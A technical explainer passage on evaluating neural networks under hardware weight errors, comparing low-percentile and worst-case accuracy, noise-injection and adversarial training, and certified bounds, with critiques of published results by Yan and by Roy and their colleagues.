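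A check at a failure rate of about one in 1,000 would have missed the problem. At a threshold that the system crosses 1.4 times in 1,000 draws, the second route causes 95% of the crossings, so a sampler that covered only that route would give an estimate 5% too low. At a threshold crossed eight times in 100,000 draws, the same sampler would predict about three. The tester should therefore compare the two methods at several thresholds, including the rarest that the plain runs can measure, and check whether the gap between their estimates grows. It also helps to compare the failures themselves, because if the plain runs fail through different layers or confuse different classes, the faster method has probably missed a region.

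Both methods use the same perturbation law, so their agreement is no evidence that the law is right. Rare probabilities are very sensitive to the law. In the linear case with β = 4.75, raising the standard deviation of every weight's error by 10% raises the failure probability from about one in a million to almost eight in a million. Measuring p to within 10% is therefore of little use if the device noise is known no more accurately than that.

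## Should a tester report a low percentile or the worst case?

A low percentile describes the chips a manufacturer can expect to produce, while the worst case covers every chip the specification allows. The same network can do well on one measure and fail badly on the other.

Much of the published dispute took place within one research group. In July 2022, Yan and colleagues wrote that safety-critical applications must consider worst-case performance "regardless of its likelihood". A year later, Yan and colleagues called worst-case analyses impractical and proposed a low percentile instead. By December 2023, Yan and colleagues again argued for the worst case, however improbable. Yan, Hu and Shi co-wrote all three papers. In March 2026, Qin and colleagues, from the same group, warned of a critical gap between average-case tests and worst-case behaviour.

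### The case for the percentile

The July 2023 paper argues that average accuracy is not enough for aircraft, self-driving cars and medical devices, where even a very improbable failure is unacceptable. But it also argues that the worst perturbation found by search is too extreme to matter, because its likelihood is below 10^−100, which "can be safely ignored in common natural environments". The paper uses the 1st percentile as a compromise, intended to give a realistic lower limit on accuracy that leaves out extreme cases.

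A low percentile is also more practical to report. Anyone who knows the perturbation law can repeat a percentile test and get a similar answer, whereas the worst case found by a search depends on how the search is done. Designing for the worst case can also require much tighter limits on weight errors. As described earlier, ConvNet needed a cap of 0.003 per weight, a tenth of the usual one, to keep accuracy in the worst case found within about five points of nominal. An engineer could spend a great deal of programming time guarding against a pattern of errors that no chip will ever have.

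### Where the figure of 10^−100 comes from

The July 2023 paper gives the figure twice without deriving it, and cites Yan and colleagues' 2022 paper as its source. The figure does not appear in the 2022 paper's preprint or conference version. Yan and colleagues kept both the figure and the citation when they published the July 2023 paper.

If each weight's error is independent and uniform between −0.03 and 0.03, the chance that a given error lands within 0.003 of its most harmful value is 5%. The chance that 77 errors all do so is 0.05^77, or about 10^−100. Even a small classifier has tens of thousands of weights, so the probability of drawing a close copy of the worst perturbation is far below 10^−100.

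But under this law, a region of the same size around any other perturbation is just as improbable, including the errors of a perfectly good chip, and every chip has some pattern of errors. A safety case needs the failure probability, which is the total probability of all perturbations that push accuracy below the threshold. In the earlier linear example with a million weights, accuracy collapsed at six standard deviations, a level reached in about one in a billion draws, while the worst perturbation was 1,732 standard deviations out.

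The experiments support a much weaker limit than 10^−100. If none of 100,000 independent runs fails, the failure probability is at most 0.003% with 95% confidence, which still allows 300 bad chips in 10 million. The 10^−100 limit depends on the assumed law for the remaining 95 orders of magnitude.

Even if the figure of 10^−100 were correct, it would not justify reporting the 1st percentile. About 100,000 of 10 million chips would fall below the reported accuracy, and the percentile does not limit how far below. A tester who only wants to exclude extremely improbable events can set a limit of one failure in a million and measure it with the methods in the previous section.

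### Unknown errors, attackers and wrong laws

Roy and colleagues object to treating the device as a random draw, because a fabricated device has fixed errors whose values are "unknown rather than random". For example, a supplier may guarantee that an optical component sits within 0.3 pixels of its intended position, then ship a whole batch with the component at the same edge of that range. The specification allows this, so a guarantee based on the specification has to cover it.

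This objection is strongest when the engineer has tolerances but no measurements. A factory that has measured thousands of chips can estimate a distribution, whose percentiles are more useful to a company running a large fleet than to a hospital that owns one machine.

Checking the accuracy of every programmed chip instead of a random sample, as the 2022 paper and its December 2023 successor both suggest, avoids part of the problem. A chip that scores 60% then fails the check, however improbable its errors were. The percentile can then be used to forecast yield. If the 1st percentile equals the required accuracy, about 1% of chips will fail. The check cannot cover errors that develop later, such as the 60-day drift described earlier, so those still need their own law or tolerance set.

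Deliberate attacks are a separate case, which the phrase "natural environments" excludes. In the bit-flip experiments by Rakin and colleagues, 13 chosen flips ruined a classifier that 100 random flips barely affected. The probability of those 13 flips occurring by chance is no guide to whether an attacker will make them. It is more useful to ask what the attacker can change, which defines a tolerance set. This concern applies mainly to digital memory, since an attacker would need far more control to adjust millions of analogue weights by chosen amounts.

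The assumed error distribution may also be wrong. Both 2023 papers treat device errors as independent, and very small probabilities are extremely sensitive to this assumption. Suppose 1,000 weights affect the loss equally and in the same direction, their errors are normally distributed, and the network fails when the loss rises by 21.3 times the standard deviation it would have if the errors were independent.

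| Correlation between each pair of errors | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 10^−100 |
| 0.01 | about 7 in 100 billion |
| 0.1 | 1.7% |

If the weights pushed the loss in different directions, the effects of a shared error would partly cancel and correlation would matter less. But a tester would have to know the correlations very precisely before relying on a figure like 10^−100.

### Training for a percentile or for the worst case

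The choice of target also affects how engineers train a network. They often defend against device errors by injecting noise during training. Each step adds a random perturbation to the weights, calculates the gradient at the perturbed weights, and removes the perturbation before updating. The noise usually follows a Gaussian that matches the hardware.

To raise the 1st percentile, the July 2023 paper uses right-censored Gaussian noise, which replaces every draw above two standard deviations with that cut-off. The method adjusts the size of the noise during training. The table gives LeNet's resulting 1st percentile accuracy, in per cent, from 10,000 runs. Device error is in units of the gap between storage levels.

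| Standard deviation of device error | No noise in training | Gaussian noise | Right-censored noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70.72 | 95.59 | 95.99 |
| 0.2 | 19.81 | 66.04 | 77.82 |
| 0.3 | 8.58 | 23.09 | 38.51 |
| 0.4 | 6.05 | 10.38 | 17.94 |

At the mildest error level, almost all of the gain comes from injecting noise of any kind. Censoring helps more when the errors are larger. On CIFAR-10, the new method raised 1st-percentile accuracy above that of Gaussian noise by up to 25.09 points for VGG-8 and 26.01 for ResNet-18.

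The paper's explanation for these gains is doubtful. It argues that a steeper loss at the trained weights improves the percentile, so the injected noise should have a nonzero mean. The derivation approximates the bell curve with a flat density, which is inaccurate in the tail. For example, a single weight might have an error d with a standard deviation of 1 that changes the loss by sd + d²/2, where s is the slope. The 99th percentile of the change is 3.3 when s is 0 and 5.0 when s is 1, so the steeper slope makes the percentile worse in this case.

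Cutting off the noise at two standard deviations also shifts its mean by less than 1% of the standard deviation. Some of the gain may come from tuning the noise size, since the Gaussian baseline had no such tuning. However, right-censored noise beat three related kinds of noise by at least 8.76 points in one LeNet test, and tuning may not explain that result.

#### Adding adversarial training

To improve the worst case, the December 2023 paper adds adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbations chosen to harm it. Each training step makes one signed gradient step to a harmful perturbation and calculates the loss there. It calculates a second loss under right-censored noise, then updates the weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two. These are the searched worst accuracies for ConvNet on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

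| Cap on each weight's error | Ordinary training | Right-censored noise | Noise and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.93 | 84.52 | 84.17 |
| 0.01 | 12.20 | 34.16 | 56.05 |
| 0.02 | 3.34 | 8.86 | 16.05 |
| 0.03 | 1.51 | 4.30 | 10.13 |
| 0.04 | 0.68 | 2.85 | 10.74 |

The published table labels its rows as device variation from 0 to 0.40. The caps above are a tenth of those values because the labels seem to be ten times too large. The 1.51% in the row for 0.30 matches a result that the same paper gives for a cap of 0.03.

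Noise training alone improved worst-case accuracy, and adversarial training added another 22 points at a cap of 0.01. At the usual cap of 0.03, even the best network was close to random guessing. It also lost 1.8 points of nominal accuracy.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The same paper reports 67.09% for ConvNet after adversarial training alone at a cap of 0.03. That method is a special case of the combined one, so a well-tuned combination should do at least as well. The two figures therefore probably come from different test conditions. The results for ordinary noise training also conflict, since the worst accuracy found by search for ConvNet is 63.71% in the 2022 paper and 3.71% in the 2023 paper.

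Adversarial training can also make a network look safer than it is by making its weaknesses harder for the search to find. The final column rises slightly between caps of 0.03 and 0.04. A single network's true worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the cap increases, because the larger tolerance set contains the smaller one. Either the networks in those rows differ or the search missed a worse perturbation.

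Roy and colleagues guarded against this by testing their models with searches not used in training. Their best method took models already trained on random devices and trained them further, using a random device for half of the batches and a device found by two gradient steps for the other half. Compared with further training on random devices alone, this reduced the searched error by an average of 13% to 44%, depending on the task. It gave the lowest error of all six training methods for every task and seed, including under the unfamiliar searches, but the extra gradient steps required more computation.

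#### Decisions that change

The better training method can depend on which of the two targets is used. For the heat exchanger, Roy and colleagues compared a method that keeps the optical masks smooth with one that looks for weights where the loss is flat. On the worst of 200 random devices, the flat-loss models had an error of 0.531%, compared with 0.635% for the smooth ones. On the device found by search, the smooth models did better, with an error of 1.22% compared with 1.38%.

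The choice of target also affects how precisely a factory must program its chips. In the 2022 paper, adversarial training raised the largest cap that kept accuracy within about five points of nominal. The cap rose from 0.003 to 0.005 for ConvNet and from 0.005 to 0.008 for ResNet-18. A looser cap reduces programming time, but both new caps are still much tighter than 0.03. An engineer who only needs a good 1st percentile may not need to tighten the cap at all.

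### Eleven heat-exchanger models

The two standards lead to opposite conclusions about Roy and colleagues' heat-exchanger models, which predict pressure and velocity across a slice of a tube. The researchers calculated the mean pressure over the slice from each prediction, and these means average 6.19 kilopascals. Before running the search, they set illustrative thresholds of 1%, 2% and 5% of that average.

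At the 1% threshold, about 62 pascals, 11 models passed the 59-run test used in nuclear safety analysis, and none of their 1,000 random devices exceeded the threshold. But for each of the 11 models, a search of about 7,000 evaluations found a device within tolerance that exceeded it. The researchers measured all these errors on cases the search had not used.

Both results are correct. Under uniform sampling, 1,000 runs with no failures put an upper bound of 0.30% on a single model's probability of exceeding the threshold, with 95% confidence. The models pass if up to one device in 100 may exceed the threshold, but fail if every device within tolerance must stay below it. Further random runs would be a very slow way to discover that failure.

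The count of 11 depends on the threshold. The errors are also averages over operating conditions, so a device that passes on average may still have an error above 1% under some conditions.

### Certified bounds

A search doesn't show how much worse the true worst case could be. A certified bound proves that no perturbation in the tolerance set can cause more than a certain error. If that bound meets the requirement, so does the worst case, and the tester doesn't need to know how likely any perturbation is.

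The simplest method carries a range of possible values through the network. In the toy "cat" classifier, one weight lies between 0.47 and 0.53 and the other between −0.43 and −0.37. With inputs 1 and 1.2, the total lies between 0.47 − 0.516 = −0.046 and 0.53 − 0.444 = 0.086. These limits are exact because each weight appears only once.

In deeper networks the ranges grow too wide, because the method doesn't account for different neurons depending on the same weights and inputs. Suppose two neurons both output the same value x, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method gives a range of −1 to 1. This excess width builds up from layer to layer.

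Šíma and Vidnerová, in *Weight-Rounding Error in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this growth in a three-layer network with weights rounded to 16 bits. The widest error range for a single neuron was about ±0.016 in the first layer, ±2.7 in the second and ±85 in the third. The actual error summed over all outputs was below 0.1 on every test image. Some untested input could cause a larger error, but Šíma and Vidnerová judged the bounds too loose for practical use.

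#### Why exact answers are hard

Šíma and Vidnerová also prove that finding the largest error that a given rounding can cause on any input is NP-hard, even for two-layer networks. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the network's size.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle is to decide whether variables can be set to 0 or 1 so that each of several groups of three contains exactly one 1. Each input stands for a variable, and each group contributes its maximum to the output only if one of its inputs is 1 and the other two are 0. The output can therefore reach the sum of these maximums only if the puzzle has a solution. Rounding the last layer's weights to zero makes the rounding error equal to the original output, so finding the largest error solves the puzzle.

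This result concerns the worst input for a fixed perturbation, whereas a worst-case weight test looks for the worst perturbation on fixed inputs. That problem is also hard if tolerances can differ between weights. If an extra layer in front of the network receives a constant input of 1, and only that layer's weights can vary, each between 0 and 1, those weights act exactly like the inputs in the proof. The result doesn't rule out useful bounds for particular networks, and an inexact bound may be tight enough.

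Šíma and Vidnerová get more informative estimates by examining the regions around individual test images. Their networks are linear within any region where the same neurons stay active, so linear programming can find the largest error there exactly. The estimate covers inputs beyond the test images themselves, but not those in the regions between the ones they checked.

#### The bound for the optical processor

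Roy and colleagues used a Taylor model to calculate the upper bound mentioned earlier. A Taylor model replaces the network's response with a polynomial plus a range that contains the polynomial's error. They applied it to two porous-flow models, with ten test inputs each.

| Width of the tolerances | Certified bound ÷ highest error found |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5% of normal | 1.01–1.09 |
| 1% of normal | 2.03–2.46 |
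| Normal | 600 million–850 million |

With the narrowest tolerances, the largest error found by the search is close to the upper bound, so together they narrow down the worst case for those inputs to a small range. With the normal tolerances, if the search found an error of 6%, the bound would guarantee only that the error stays below about 4 billion per cent. The experiment does not show how much of this gap comes from the strong nonlinearity of the optics and how much from the looseness of the bounding method. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate.

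### What a report should state

Roy and colleagues recommend pairing random tests with a search, because random tests estimate how often errors exceed a threshold and a search shows how large errors can get. A tester needs to give separate supporting details for the estimated frequency and the largest error found.

| Detail | Percentile or failure probability | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations | The law, including any correlations and which errors stay fixed during a run | The tolerance set, and the reason for its limits |
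| Amount of testing | The number of runs, N, and the number of networks tested | The search methods, starting points, steps and total evaluations |
| Threshold | The required accuracy, and whether the tester fixed it before the runs | The required accuracy, and whether the search broke it |
| Strength of the claim | A confidence bound, its level, and whether it is one-sided or two-sided | The searched worst, plus a certified bound if there is one |
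| Data | Accuracy on held-out images, and how many there were | Accuracy on images that the search did not use |

A tester who reports a percentile should also give the value's rank, such as the 100th lowest of 10,000. If they use importance sampling to measure a rare failure, they should give the share of the estimate that comes from the largest correction factor.

Here is how the two claims might read for an invented network:

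- "We drew independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. In 1,000 runs on 10,000 held-out images, accuracy never fell below 85%, a threshold we had fixed in advance. The failure probability under this law is at most 0.30%, with one-sided 95% confidence."
- "We allowed every weight to move by up to 0.03. Eight gradient searches of 30 steps each, using 1,000 separate images, found a perturbation that lowers accuracy to 12% on the same 10,000 held-out images. The true worst case may be lower, and we have no certified bound."
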